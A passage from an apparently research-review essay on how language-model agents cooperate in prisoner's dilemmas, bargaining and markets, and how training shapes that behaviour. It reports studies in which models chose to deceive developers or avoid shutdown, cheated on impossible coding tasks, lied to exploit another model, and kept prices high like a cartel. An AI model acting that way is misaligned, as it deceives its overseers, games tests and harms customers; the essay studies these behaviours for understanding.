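| **Moving first** | 30% | 97% |
| **Replying to cooperation** | 31% | 98% |
| **Replying to defection** | 6% | 2% |

GPT-4o reciprocated almost perfectly, but it hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. For a player replying to a cooperator, cooperation is worthwhile if the guilt weight is at least (T − R)/(T − S). That threshold ranged from 0.08 to 0.56 across the six games. People cooperated with cooperators 50% of the time in the game with the lowest threshold and 15% of the time in the game with the highest. GPT-4o did so at least 90% of the time in every game. It also cooperated far more than it expected others to, predicting that 67% of second movers would return cooperation.

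Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function to these choices that combines guilt, envy and the *homo moralis* weight. The best-fitting guilt weight was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people, and the envy weight was 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for people. But 0.61 is above the threshold in all six dilemmas, so GPT-4o would make much the same choices in them whether it disliked being ahead or followed a rule of cooperating with cooperators. Lu and colleagues suspect that it follows a fixed rule, and warn against reading the weights as its real motives.

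Imitating what people do in such experiments wouldn't produce this much cooperation, since a perfect imitator would defect against 69% of cooperators. The extra cooperation may come from what people write about how one ought to behave, or from training to be helpful. But OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, small models that specialise in reasoning about science and code, almost never cooperated in the same dilemmas.

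A model that nearly always cooperates when it moves first is easy to exploit, because a selfish partner can defect in reply. Instructions did little to change this behavior in GPT-4o, which still cooperated at high rates when Lu and colleagues told it that it was purely self-interested.

### What examples teach

Imitation learning trains a model to predict what comes next in its examples, whether or not the behaviour is worth copying. If the examples show people helping partners who helped them and paying to harm partners who cheated, the model learns both habits, because both make the next move easier to predict. A model trained on the choices of Falk and colleagues' participants, for example, would learn to punish defectors even when the punishment had no later benefit.

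A record of a choice also leaves out the reason for it. The same act of punishment could come from deterrence, envy or revenge, and each motive would lead to different behaviour in situations that the examples don't cover. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, cite earlier work in which large models played sensible but "unforgiving" strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is consistent with the models having learned retaliation better than reconciliation, though nobody has traced the habit to particular human examples.

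*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that text about AI affects how a model behaves. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI systems. They then gave each model situations in which an AI could behave well or misbehave, for example by deceiving its developers or avoiding being shut down, and recorded how often the model chose the bad option. For some models, they added training documents generated from one set of these situations. A second set of situations had no matching documents.

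| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations with matching documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training data. Those about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than those about badly behaved AI, whose effect didn't carry over to new situations. Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training as chat assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Oddly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also behaved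 better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

Tice and colleagues didn't test cooperation in a game. Their models chose between two written options, which is easier than resisting temptation over many rounds. The training documents also explained why the AI they described had rejected the bad option, so the models learned from reasons as well as examples. A designer could use the same method to teach measured retaliation, with stories in which an agent punishes a betrayal once and then forgives, but the researchers didn't try this.

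### Rewards for moral conduct

Tennant and colleagues took a more explicit approach by writing moral principles into the reward. They compared four rewards by training a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T=4, R=3, P=1 and S=0. In each round, the model saw the payoffs and both players' previous moves, then chose between "action1" and "action2".

| Reward | What the model receives in each round |
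|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Its own payoff |
| **Utilitarian** | Its own payoff plus its partner's |
| **Norm** | −3 if it defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| **Selfish plus norm** | Its own payoff, minus 3 if it breaks the norm |

The utilitarian reward is altruism with a weight of 1, so cooperating is best whatever the partner does. The norm resembles guilt with a fixed standard, except that it depends on the partner's previous move instead of the current one. The norm also requires less information, because the model only has to remember one move, whereas the utilitarian reward requires somebody to measure the partner's payoff during training.

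The combined reward makes tit-for-tat the best strategy even for an agent that considers only the current round. Defecting gains 1 point from the game, but it loses 3 for breaking the norm if the partner has just cooperated. If the partner has just defected, the norm doesn't apply, so defecting is better. Tit-for-tat is also the best strategy in the running example (T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0), where defecting gains 1 or 2 points and the penalty is still 3.

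Training against a tit-for-tat partner mostly produced the intended behaviour. The model trained on the norm almost never defected on a partner that had just cooperated, and the one trained on the utilitarian reward learned mutual cooperation. The model trained on the combined reward cooperated about half the time but avoided breaking the norm. Training two models together gave similar results, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

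The selfish reward taught the model to defect against tit-for-tat, which is surprising because constant defection earns about 1 point a round and constant cooperation earns 3. The training method probably treated each round as a separate decision, so the model never learned that defecting would reduce its later rewards. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), who used the same software library in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, point out that its standard version works only for one-off decisions. If this is the reason, the experiment shows that a moral reward can make a model cooperate even when it ignores later rounds, but it doesn't show that a selfish model that considered them would have defected.

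Tennant and colleagues also trained a model to be selfish for 500 episodes and then switched to a moral reward for another 500. During training, it didn't cooperate as much as models that had moral rewards throughout, but it behaved much like them in later tests. The selfish habit was therefore not hard to reverse, at least in a small model after a short time.

The tests on other games are less reassuring about what the models had learned. Models trained on the norm still almost never defected against a cooperator. Models trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated in every game, including one in which both players get 4 points each if they defect and 1 each if they cooperate. A utilitarian would defect in that game, so these models had learned to prefer a particular action rather than to maximise the total payoff. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2",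 the models' behaviour also changed, which suggests that what they had learned depended partly on the labels.

### Learning from worked calculations

Lu and colleagues tried to teach GPT-4o a utility function by training it on worked examples. They made two versions of the model, one selfish and one *homo moralis*, with a weight of 1/2 on what would happen if both players acted alike. Each version learned from 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with random payoffs. Every example contained the payoffs, step-by-step reasoning and the strategy that maximised the chosen utility, assuming the partner would cooperate as often as people had. In most examples, the target utility led to a different strategy than alternatives such as altruism or a dislike of inequality would have.

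| | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | *Homo moralis* version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moving first** | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| **Replying to cooperation** | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| **Replying to defection** | 2% | 0% | 6% |

The *homo moralis* version responded to payoffs in a way the original model hadn't. In the game with T=90, R=45, P=15 and S=10, it returned cooperation only 32% of the time. This was the only one of the six games in which exploiting and being exploited equally often would earn more on average (50 points) than mutual cooperation (45). An agent that evaluates its strategy by what would happen if everyone followed it has a reason to defect there.

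The selfish version was less coherent. It always cooperated when it moved first, even though its own estimates of partners' replies implied that defecting would have earned more in every game. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was the right answer. If so, the model learned to favor cooperating first as well as how to work out the right move.

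Its behaviour in a bargaining game suggests the same thing. One player could propose to keep 85 points and give the other 15, and if the other refused, both got 10. A selfish responder should accept, since 15 is more than 10, and *homo moralis* has no reason to refuse either. But the selfish version refused every time and the *homo moralis* version refused 98% of the time, while the original model had accepted in 54% of cases. Refusing gives up 5 points to make the proposer lose 75, which looks like envy or spite, although neither was in the utility functions that Lu and colleagues used for training. The selfish version had answered every prisoner's dilemma with "Cooperate first, then defect", and it may have carried the "then defect" part over to the bargaining game, where it meant refusing.

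Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices in a market with two sellers. When the instructions hinted at collusion, the original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, and the *homo moralis* version charged the least of the three. When the instructions stressed competition, the *homo moralis* version priced below the level that two selfish sellers would choose. That is good for customers, but its utility function implies a price above the selfish level. A *homo moralis* seller considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, and two sellers with equal prices earn the most at the monopoly price. The model may have learned a general idea of moral conduct from its examples that happened to favour customers.

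The *homo moralis* version ended with a fitted weight of 0.41 on acting alike, fairly close to the 0.5 in its examples, but its fitted guilt weight fell only from 0.61 to 0.44 when it should have fallen to zero. A few hundred examples can therefore move a large model most of the way towards a chosen preference in the kind of game it was trained on. A designer would have to test whether the preference carries over to other games.

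### Training for good conduct in general

If lessons from one game transfer poorly, a designer might train for broader traits in realistic situations and hope that cooperation follows. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested how widely such training generalises in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote conversations covering fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, in twelve fields including health, law and business. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, which determined the reward. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with this material and compared the result with a model that had received the same amount of ordinary training.

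The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 tests unrelated to the training set, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Training on health conversations alone improved scores on 17 of 19 tests in other fields. For example, the score on a test of whether the model avoids cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

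Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether the conversations or the rewards were responsible. When they kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they examined. Tice and colleagues, in contrast, found that reading about good behaviour was enough, but the methods differ. A model trained to predict text learns from whatever the text describes, while reinforcement learning moves a model towards whatever earns a reward.

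The training also raised the model's refusal rate from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday requests and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused.

They report no games between agents, so it isn't clear how such a model would treat a partner with opposing interests. Fairness and honesty should make it less likely to exploit others. But a model that is fair to everyone could be as easy to exploit as GPT-4o, unless it also learned to stop cooperating with partners that exploit it.

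### What happens when models train on their own payoffs

Training an agent to earn more for its owner is an obvious step for a company, but it can remove whatever cooperation the model started with. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

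- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs were those of the running example. The prompt called the moves A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise the game.
- **Dividing items.** Two agents claim shares of hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to an agent, and both can see all the values. If they claim more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to their claims.
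- **Dividing coins.** Each agent has a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The agent with the winning hand values every coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each and then make their claims.

In the last two games, the pair earns the most if everything goes to the agent that values it more. An agent that gives way in one round can expect its partner to give way in another.

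Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model played against itself and maximised its own payoff, made every model greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' scores started above the 1 point a round that two defectors earn and drifted down towards it. In the item game, the models learned to claim as much as possible of every item, even those they hardly valued. In the coin game, they told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. Garcia Segura and colleagues independently found that two language models learning together in a prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting against each other.

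Greedy agents can also exploit much larger models. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to play the coin game against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which wasn't being trained and ran at its lowest reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to outscore the larger one. One of its tricks was to claim that its scissors beat GPT-OSS-120B's rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The larger model used its reasoning for arithmetic and didn't check whether its partner was lying. In a single run, the small model learned to do the same against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model.

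One remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both payoffs, as Tennant and colleagues did with their utilitarian reward. In the coin game, agents trained this way earned 49.9 points a round with each other, almost the maximum of 50. Against greedy agents, they earned 17.5 and their partners earned 50.6, because learning to value everyone equally had not taught them to defend themselves.

#### Advantage Alignment

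Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that three of them had earlier helped to develop for small neural networks. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if things went better than usual afterwards. The advantage of an action is how much better, measured as the agent's total reward from that round on minus its average in comparable games. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage with

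*A*ₜ + *w* × δ × *B*ₜ × (δ*A*ₜ₋₁ + δ²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …),

where *A*ₜ is the agent's advantage in round *t*, *B*ₜ is its partner's, δ is the discount factor and *w* sets the strength of the new term. The sum in brackets covers the agent's earlier rounds and gives recent ones more weight. If the result is positive, training makes the action more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

The new term multiplies how well the agent has been doing by how well its action turns out for the partner. It therefore reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing better than usual, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing worse.

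Take *w* = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the values that Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that defecting now has an advantage of 1 for the agent and −3 for its partner. Ordinary training would make defection more likely in any case. Suppose also that the partner cheated in the previous round, the only earlier one, so that the agent's advantage was −2. The result is then

1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (−3) × (0.9 × −2) = 3.43,

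and training reinforces defection even more strongly. If the partner cooperated and the agent's advantage was +2, the result is −1.43, and training discourages defection. The agent is in effect learning with a weight of −0.81 on its partner's advantage in the first case and +0.81 in the second, like a spiteful agent after a betrayal and an altruist after a favour.

Even in the last round, when retaliation can no longer change what the partner does, the formula reinforces harming a partner that has cheated. This makes the threat to retaliate believable, but it may also make the trained agent behave more like a vengeful agent than one that punishes only to deter. Piche and colleagues didn't test for this difference in motive.

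The new term can also backfire because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so an agent can increase the term by doing badly itself and then harming its partner. Piche and colleagues saw agents learn to lower their own advantages when *w* was too large, and they chose the smallest value that reliably prevented greedy play.

#### How the methods compare

The table gives the average points per round that each agent earned with each partner in the two division games. The 127.5 for two cooperators in the item game follows from the game's rules, and the other numbers are from Piche and colleagues' experiments.

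| Agent | With its own kind | With a cooperator | With a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Items: greedy** | 82.5 | 141.7 | 82.5 |
| **Items: always cooperative** | 127.5 | 127.5 | 68.3 |
| **Items: Advantage Alignment** | 109.8 | 134.0 | 82.0 |
| **Coins: greedy** | 27.5 | 50.6 | 27.5 |
| **Coins: trained on the sum** | 49.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| **Coins: Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 44.9 | 26.2 |

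Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost very little to greedy partners. These partners scored 86.5 points with them in the item game and 30.0 in the coin game, while cooperative partners scored 102.7 and 37.1. So although a selfish partner does better by being greedy with an agent that always cooperates, it does better by cooperating with one trained with Advantage Alignment. Piche and colleagues confirmed this in the coin game, where a new selfish agent learned to cooperate when trained against an agent that had finished training with Advantage Alignment.

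In the prisoner's dilemma, two Advantage Alignment agents earned 2.96 points a round each out of a possible 3. Without the term that Advantage Alignment adds, they earned 1. Against a defector, they lost the first round and then defected, much as tit-for-tat does. In the item game, however, they took more than their share from partners that always cooperated, earning 134.0 points to the cooperator's 102.7.

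The averages include runs that ended in greedy play, two of the eight in each division game. If those two earned the greedy payoff, the other six averaged about 119 points with their own kind in the item game and 46 in the coin game, close to full cooperation. A designer could train several agents and discard the greedy ones, at several times the expense. But the method failed completely on Olmo 3, a model from another family, which began to produce malformed text in all three runs. Piche and colleagues hadn't adjusted the settings for that model.

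Training partners also mattered. Each agent played about half its games against earlier versions of itself. Without this variety, agents in the item game earned 82.7, no better than greedy ones. Weis and colleagues also found that selfish agents learned to cooperate only when they trained with varied opponents. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the division games, where it is harder to judge whether a partner has cooperated.

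Advantage Alignment needs access to the partner's rewards during training, though the finished agent doesn't. A company could provide that access by training copies of its own model together, as Piche and colleagues did. All three games had only two players, so the agent always knew whom to retaliate against.

Piche and colleagues came closest to directly comparing designs in language models. They tested selfish, altruistic and reciprocating agents built from the same Qwen model, but didn't include a guilt term or an agent trained on human demonstrations. Tennant and colleagues compared a norm with altruism, and Lu and colleagues compared selfishness with *homo moralis*, each using a different model and different games. No published study seems to have compared guilt, imitation and punishment in the same language models. Differences between these results may therefore come from the models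 or the training methods as much as from the dispositions.

### Does the training last?

An agent may face hostile instructions or further training after its designer has finished with it. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the effect of further training by teaching models to give bad medical advice, which often makes a model behave badly in other ways too. On a general test of misalignment, the score fell by 0.08 for the model with beneficial training and by 0.36 for a model that hadn't yet had any reinforcement learning. This comparison can't show that the beneficial training made the difference, because any long period of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change.

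Partners can influence an agent that is still learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one model to steer another. The steering model updated only after its partner had updated several times, so it could learn how its moves affected the partner's later behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, it led the partner into being exploited. Piche and colleagues' agents resisted exploitation after they had stopped learning, but they might not resist a partner like this while still learning. The agents' owners can also undo cooperation without retraining anything. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), larger groups settled on selfish strategies when simulated users copied whoever earned more.

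Moral training offers some protection against hostile instructions. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) found that it made a fairly large model much more resistant to prompts that assigned it an immoral persona, though the model became less accurate on an ethics test and still partly complied when asked to play a named fictional schemer. But in research from March 2026, fine-tuning on as few as 36 items from personality questionnaires gave leading models antisocial traits that showed up well beyond the questionnaires. An agent's good record with earlier partners is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave after its owner fine-tunes it again, even if the new training seems unrelated to cooperation.

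## How do people respond to agents built to cooperate?

In most of these tests, the agents dealt with other programs. Many agents will also deal with people, who may treat a machine differently from a person even when both behave the same way. People also decide which agents to use, and agents that cooperate with each other can harm people who aren't involved.

### Do people exploit kind machines?

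In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people in the United States played games once, for money, with either an anonymous person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

One was a trust game. The first player could end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chose between giving both players 70 points and taking 100, which left the first player with nothing. The table shows how often participants cooperated in this game and four others.

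| Game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game, last move | 43% | 22% |

Participants mostly exploited the AI when they earned more by doing so. Distrust can't explain the gap in the second row, because those players already knew that their partner had trusted them. Participants also expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from people. A wish to beat the machine doesn't seem to be the reason either. In the stag hunt, a player who defects on a cooperator finishes ahead of them but earns less than by cooperating, and the gap in that game was small and not statistically significant.

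In the reciprocity game, the second player can let the first choose between an equal split and taking everything, but cannot gain anything extra by doing so. Most participants took everything from an AI that had done them this favour, and they felt less guilty about it than those who had exploited a person. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a second player in the trust game shares equally if their guilt weight is at least 0.3. If guilt were the only motive, three quarters of participants would have had a weight that high towards a person, but only a third towards an AI.

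Unconditional altruism would leave an agent worse off with people who treat it as a machine. An agent that always trusts would earn about 24 points on average from second players who treated it that way, less than the 30 it could get by ending the game. It would earn about 53 from those who treated it like a person.

A guilt term makes an agent safer only if the agent knows how people treat machines. The prisoner's dilemma in these experiments had T=100, R=70, P=30 and S=0. In that game, an agent with a guilt weight of 0.7 and no envy cooperates if it thinks its partner has at least a 43% chance of cooperating. An agent that learned from games between people would estimate 49% and cooperate. People's actual rate of cooperation with an AI was 36%, so the agent should have defected. Its guilt wouldn't make its partner more likely to cooperate, because the partner sees only the agent's moves.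 Visible guilt protected agents in the evolutionary models, but people would have to believe a machine's guilt was real before it could affect how they behave.

The pattern may not hold everywhere. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. Second players in the trust game shared equally 66% of the time with a person and 56% with an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants cooperated 41% of the time with a person and 42% with an AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. If second players shared equally 56% of the time, an agent that always trusted them would earn about 39 points on average, more than it would by ending the game.

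The study was too small to show that people in Japan treat machines and people alike. If the gap it observed was real, a study of that size had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The difference between the countries was statistically significant in the trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. No person benefited from the AI's points, whereas a real agent usually has an owner who loses when somebody exploits it. This may make little difference, because American participants in the earlier experiments still exploited an AI that earned money for an institution.

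People may cooperate less when they merely suspect that AI is involved. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), groups of four played a public goods game in which each person could contribute up to 20 tokens. Some participants, who couldn't use AI themselves, learned that others in their group might consult it. They contributed 7.39 tokens on average, about 22% less than the 9.53 contributed when nobody could use AI. They also felt more distant from the rest of the group. The share of people willing to match others' contributions hardly changed, so the possibility of AI use may mainly have affected what participants expected of one another.

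An agent could avoid some of this by hiding that it is an AI. Atella-Suri and Kube cite an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots got more cooperation than people did, until participants learned they were playing with bots. But Karpus and colleagues warn that people who can't tell whether their partner is human may start to exploit other people too.

### Does a fair agent do better than a kind one?

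Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, looked for a way to close the gap without hiding the machine. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with T=80, R=70, P=40 and S=10. Each round brought a new partner, and the two exchanged two messages each before choosing. The partners were either people or agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which had one of three personas:

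- **Cooperative:** maximise your partner's payoff as well as your own.
- **Fair:** maximise your own payoff, but also care about fairness and your partner's payoff, though less than about your own.
- **Selfish:** maximise only your own payoff.

When students knew that their partners were machines, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as with people. They cooperated less with cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and less still with selfish agents, by about one standard deviation. The results were similar when the researchers told students only that their partners might be machines or people.

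The cooperative agents always kept their promises, and students rated them as more trustworthy than people. But students broke agreements with these agents more often than with the fair agents, which sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected. Experts who read the fair agents' written reasoning thought they defected mainly to avoid being exploited or ending up behind. Wang and colleagues suggest that this made the fair agents more like people, who cooperate but stop when others don't. Students also expected others to cooperate with the fair agents, but were split on whether others would return the cooperative agents' kindness or exploit it.

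Wang and colleagues found that students cooperated most when agents occasionally broke promises. This supports building agents whose kindness has limits, but it doesn't show that broken promises help, because the analysis combined three personas that also differed in what they wrote. Cooperation was also easier in their experiment than in the American ones, because defecting on a cooperator gained 10 points instead of 30. The guilt weight needed to resist defecting was therefore only 0.14.

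People may be more likely to choose kinder agents as partners. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play Coins with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the standard version, a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. Some agents were selfish, while others avoided their partner's coins because they had the 45° target from McKee's 2020 experiments. The researchers also made half of the agents clumsy by replacing half of their moves with random ones.

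Participants preferred the considerate agents. In the last of three studies, 301 participants played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Those who saw the agent as warmer were more likely to keep it, and perceived warmth and competence together predicted the choice better than the points participants had scored. In the first two studies, participants preferred a clumsy selfish agent to a skilful selfish one, perhaps because it took fewer of their coins.

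Some participants who had taken coins from considerate agents felt bad about it. One wrote of an agent's kindness, "It made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points". McKee and colleagues note that this conflicts with the finding that Americans feel little guilt about exploiting an AI. Watching a partner hold back for a minute may affect people more than reading about a single choice. But the comments are anecdotes, and nobody in the study played with a person for comparison. An agent that people like to play with can also be easy to exploit, so its owner can't judge from its popularity whether it earns enough.

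### What if people could buy an AI that can't defect?

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model a choice between two kinds of AI. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one does whatever its owner prefers. Randomly paired people choose their AIs at the same time, see each other's choice, and then play a prisoner's dilemma once through their AIs.

Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the payoffs of the running example (T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0). Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3 and so prefer it to the 5 points from defecting on a cooperator. Nobody can tell which type another person is. Without a moral AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they think their partner is at least 50% likely to do the same. An agent with a guilt weight of 0.6 and no envy has the same threshold.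 If conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population, everybody defects and earns 1.

If the moral AI becomes available while 40% of people are conditional cooperators, a selfish person never chooses it, because an unconstrained AI lets them take 5 points from anyone with a moral AI. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI cooperates with a moral AI, because the moral AI's owner is certain to cooperate. Two people with unconstrained AIs still defect on each other.

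For a conditional cooperator, the choice of AI therefore matters only against a partner with an unconstrained one. Choosing the moral AI raises the conditional cooperator's utility from 1 to 6 if that partner is also a conditional cooperator, because both then cooperate instead of defecting, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if the partner is selfish. The gain is five times the loss, so when nobody else has a moral AI, choosing one is worthwhile only if conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population. As more of them adopt it, fewer remain whose behaviour it could change, and adoption stops when the expected gain and loss are equal.

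The table shows the result for different shares of conditional cooperators. The last two columns give average material payoffs.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them choosing the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| One sixth or less | 0% | 1 | 1 |

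When 40% of people are conditional cooperators, the moral AI raises both groups' average payoffs above 1, but selfish people gain more. Ao and Wu assume that preferences with higher payoffs slowly become more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls towards one sixth and demand for the moral AI falls to zero. If nobody had introduced the moral AI, everyone would have kept defecting and earning 1, and the share would have stayed at 40%.

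If people see a partner's AI only half the time, the moral AI is less useful, and people stop choosing it when the share of conditional cooperators falls to one third. If the AI sometimes lets its owner defect, say 20% of the time, people keep choosing it until that share falls to one seventh, because its label still leads others to cooperate and the owner can occasionally exploit them.

The third change, letting people refuse to play, can solve the problem. If everyone chooses a moral AI and refuses partners without one, even selfish people need one to find partners, and everybody earns 3. But selfish people can still earn more in other outcomes, so the right to refuse helps only if people use it this way.

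The model also leaves out an AI that must cooperate with others of its kind but defects against an unconstrained AI. Two owners of such AIs would earn 3 each, while a selfish person with an unconstrained AI would earn only 1 against them. That person would do better by switching to the constrained kind, so selection would no longer favour selfishness. Ao and Wu cite earlier work by Tennenholtz in which programs that read each other's code cooperate in much this way. The pessimistic result therefore depends on a commitment to cooperate with everyone, including defectors.

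Two of the model's other assumptions are doubtful. People can change their AI in minutes, but their preferences may take generations to change, and will hardly respond if little of their earnings depends on such encounters. The model also assumes that conditional cooperators value cooperating through a machine as much as cooperating directly. If the extra value they get from mutual cooperation fell from 3 to below 2, they would defect on a moral AI too, and nobody would want one. The experiments in the United States make such a drop plausible. An AI's commitment works only if its owner discloses the AI, but disclosure may also make others less willing to cooperate.

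### What do owners choose in practice?

People seem to choose agents that respond to others. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues put 460 people in groups of four. Each person began with 40 coins and could contribute up to 4 in each of ten rounds. If a group contributed fewer than 80 coins in total, its members had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had left. Some participants chose their contributions themselves, while others programmed an agent beforehand and couldn't change it during the game.

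Only 16 of the 284 participants who programmed agents gave them a fixed contribution. The rest made the contribution depend on what the others had given in the previous round, or on how much the group had collected. These participants paid for their agents' contributions, unlike the simulated players in Hintze and Adami's study. The form encouraged conditional rules, though, because participants had to enter a separate response to each level of contributions by others. Those who wanted a fixed contribution had to enter the same number each time.

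Groups that used agents contributed readily but often missed the target. In the first game, 42 of 71 groups with agents reached it, compared with 37 of 44 groups that played directly. When participants could choose only 0, 2 or 4 coins per round, groups with agents contributed more than the others but succeeded no more often. Contributions within the groups with agents were also less equal. An agent with a slightly wrong rule can't make up a shortfall in the last rounds, as people who play directly can. When the groups unexpectedly played again, participants whose agents had failed to reach the target raised their contributions. Terrucha and colleagues conclude that agents could help with such problems if their owners learn to adjust them.

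These participants couldn't choose an agent that cheated for them. Ao and Wu cite experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025) in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal or training examples instead of specifying each action. Machines also carried out fully dishonest instructions more often than people did. An owner who only tells an agent to raise profits may therefore get behavior they would have hesitated to ask for directly.

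### When cooperation harms a third party

One such form of conduct is fixing prices with a competitor. In studies by Andon Labs and by Lu and colleagues, AI sellers kept prices high in simulated markets, so the results don't show how often agents fix real prices. Neither study gave the sellers an explicit concern for each other's profits, but a simple example shows that such a concern could have the same effect as a cartel.

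Suppose two agents sell the same drink. Each buys it for $1 and charges either $4 or $3. Eight customers would pay up to $5 and two would pay up to $3.50. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, and split evenly if the prices are equal. Their gain is what the drinks are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Prices | A's profit | B's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $4 | $12 | $12 | $8 | $32 |
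| A charges $3, B charges $4 | $20 | $0 | $17 | $37 |
| Both charge $3 | $10 | $10 | $17 | $37 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which charging $4 counts as cooperating. A selfish seller charges $3. If each seller has an altruism weight of at least 2/3 or a guilt weight of at least 0.4 towards the other, neither wants to undercut a rival that charges $4. These are the same thresholds as in the running example. When both charge $4 instead of $3, the sellers gain $4 in total and the customers lose $9.

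The result changes if the agents value customers too. A seller that undercuts a rival charging $4 gains $8, takes $12 from the rival and gives customers $9. If it gives the rival and the customers the same weight, *a*, its utility rises by 8 − 3*a*, so it undercuts at any weight up to 1. A seller with a weight of 0.8 on its rival's profit still undercuts if it gives the customers' gain a much lower weight, as long as that weight is above about 0.18.

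Guilt is harder to extend in this way. If a seller compares itself with all ten customers as well as its rival, the guilt weight needed to keep the price at $4 rises from 0.4 to about 0.97. This helps the customers, because the rival's loss now counts for only one eleventh of the seller's guilt and is less likely to stop it from undercutting. The seller doesn't undercut out of guilt about overcharging. Undercutting widens its lead over the customers, since its profit rises by $8 and no customer gains more than $1.

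Reciprocity doesn't protect the customers either. Suppose one seller plays tit-for-tat, starting at $4. A rival that permanently undercuts it gains $8 on the first day and loses $2 on every later day. A selfish rival therefore keeps its price at $4 if the chance of another day is at least 80%, a condition that sellers who compete for months would easily meet.

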